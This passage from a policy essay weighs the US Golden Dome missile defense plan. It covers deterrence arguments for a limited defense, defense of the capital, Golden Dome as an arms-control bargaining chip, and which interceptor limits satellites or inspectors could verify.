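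Better software cannot overcome some physical obstacles, such as clouds that hide a launch or decoys that match a warhead, and someone would still have to build and launch any new sensors that AI invented. Even a perfect shield against ballistic missiles would not stop a nuclear torpedo, a low-flying cruise missile or a bomb in a shipping container.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing. Mutual vulnerability might end if one country held a large lead for several years and could turn it into hardware faster than its rivals could respond, but probably not if the lead lasted only months. Rivals cannot know in advance how long a lead would last, so they have a reason to hedge now.

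### The case for a limited defense

Supporters of Golden Dome argue that some defenses would make nuclear war less likely. In *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, Peters (2026) worries about a "cheap shot," in which a country losing a conventional war fires a few nuclear weapons at the United States and bets that Washington will back down instead of starting an all-out war. A defense that could stop about 100 missiles would take away that option, because the attacker would have to fire more than 100 to be sure of success, and an attack that large would almost certainly bring massive retaliation.

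This is a good argument about deterring small attacks, but the size of the defense is a problem. If China filled all 475 of its ICBM launchers and an American first strike destroyed 90 percent of them, about 48 missiles would remain, and a defense able to stop 100 could engage them all. A defense large enough to rule out the attack that Peters fears would therefore also threaten China's second-strike capability. A defense that could stop only ten missiles would cut China's retaliation by about a fifth, but China could get past it by firing 15 at the outset. The smaller defense would still have some value because it would force an attacker to start with a larger and more dangerous strike.

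Missile defense could even encourage limited strikes. Speakers at the webinars pointed out that a country might fire a few missiles to show resolve if it expected the defense to stop most of them, since it could then hope for a milder response. A government seems unlikely to count on this, because one warhead that got through could bring massive retaliation.

In *Missile Defense Reimagined*, the deterrence scholar Melvin Deaile compares three Cold War strategists' views on missile defense. Bernard Brodie, according to Deaile, would have objected that hardening and dispersing missiles deters an attack more cheaply than interceptors do. Thomas Schelling, who thought peace depended on both sides remaining vulnerable, would have feared that a rival might strike before the shield was finished. Herman Kahn wanted the United States to be able to survive a nuclear war, and saw defenses as a way to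 make its threats believable. Deaile recommends a restrained, layered defense, which could stop attacks by small nuclear states without convincing Russia or China that they had lost their ability to retaliate.

A defense of the capital fits this advice best. It would make a surprise attack on American leaders less likely to succeed, so a president would feel less pressure to launch missiles on an uncertain warning. The ABM Treaty allowed such a defense because it leaves most of the country exposed to retaliation. General Guetlein's 2028 goal of stopping a decapitation strike is close to this kind of defense. Such a strike would probably come from submarines near the coast, with little warning, so stopping it would require interceptors near Washington more than satellites over Siberia. Russia would also have to believe that the defense would not grow, which the Pentagon's plans for 2035 make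 difficult.

### Golden Dome as a bargaining chip

CSIS argues that Golden Dome could prompt new talks with Russia and China on arms control and crisis management. Cournoyer (2025) is much more critical of the program in *Trump's Golden Dome plan threatens to fuel a new arms race*, but also wants Washington to use it as leverage to negotiate, starting with rules for behavior in space.

In the past, such leverage depended on the United States being willing to give something up. Nixon accepted limits on Safeguard and got the ABM Treaty, while Reagan refused to confine SDI to the laboratory and left Reykjavik without an agreement.

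Nothing since January 2025 shows that Golden Dome has brought Russia or China into arms control talks. In their 2025 statement, the two countries said that American policies, including the program, put "hardly surmountable obstacles" in the way of arms control. That could be a negotiating position, but Trump has not offered to limit the program in return for anything, so nobody has tested whether such an offer would win concessions.

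### Which limits could inspectors verify?

The three governments could check some limits without cooperating. They can use satellites to count silos, bombers, submarines and large radars, and to detect interceptor flight tests. A ban on testing interceptors in orbit would be fairly easy to monitor because a collision leaves debris that other countries can track. A defender would probably not trust orbiting interceptors it had never tested against a target.

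Verifying other limits would require inspectors. Kimball wants the five largest nuclear powers to freeze their missile and bomber numbers and pledge not to add warheads to existing missiles. Satellites could verify most of the freeze but not the warhead pledge, because their images don't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. New START relied on visits to missile bases to check warhead numbers, but Russia ended its part in those visits when it suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Orbiting interceptors would be similarly hard to count. Other countries can track every satellite, but without inspections before launch, they might not know which ones carried interceptors or how many.

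Interceptors on ships are harder still to limit, because the Navy's launch tubes can also hold cruise missiles or anti-submarine weapons. A limit on SM-3s would have to cover production and storage as well as ships.

Software is the hardest part of missile defense to limit. The United States would not show its classifier to Russia or China, since the code could help them design decoys. Even if it did, its engineers could change the program the next day, so limits would have to apply to the equipment that the software controls. A ceiling on interceptors would restore some predictability by capping the worst case Russia and China must plan for. *Georgetown Security Studies Review* argues that the new competition will be difficult to measure in warheads. That is true of sensors and networks, but interceptors can still be counted.

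Some of the older safeguards survive. In June 2026 Ryabkov said that the hotlines between Moscow and Washington still worked and that Russia would keep the agreements on notifying each other of ballistic missile launches and major exercises, according to the state broadcaster Vesti. Advance notice matters more if interceptors have to fire within a minute, because it could keep a defense from attacking a test missile or a satellite launch. Speakers at the webinars wanted to extend such notice to more countries and to commercial space companies. They also suggested that if China built its own early-warning satellites and missile defenses, all three powers might see the value of agreeing not to attack one another's warning satellites.

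They thought that missile defense could be stabilizing only if it had predictable limits. If the United States could not negotiate a treaty, they thought it could set those limits on its own by announcing a maximum number of interceptors on the ground and in orbit.
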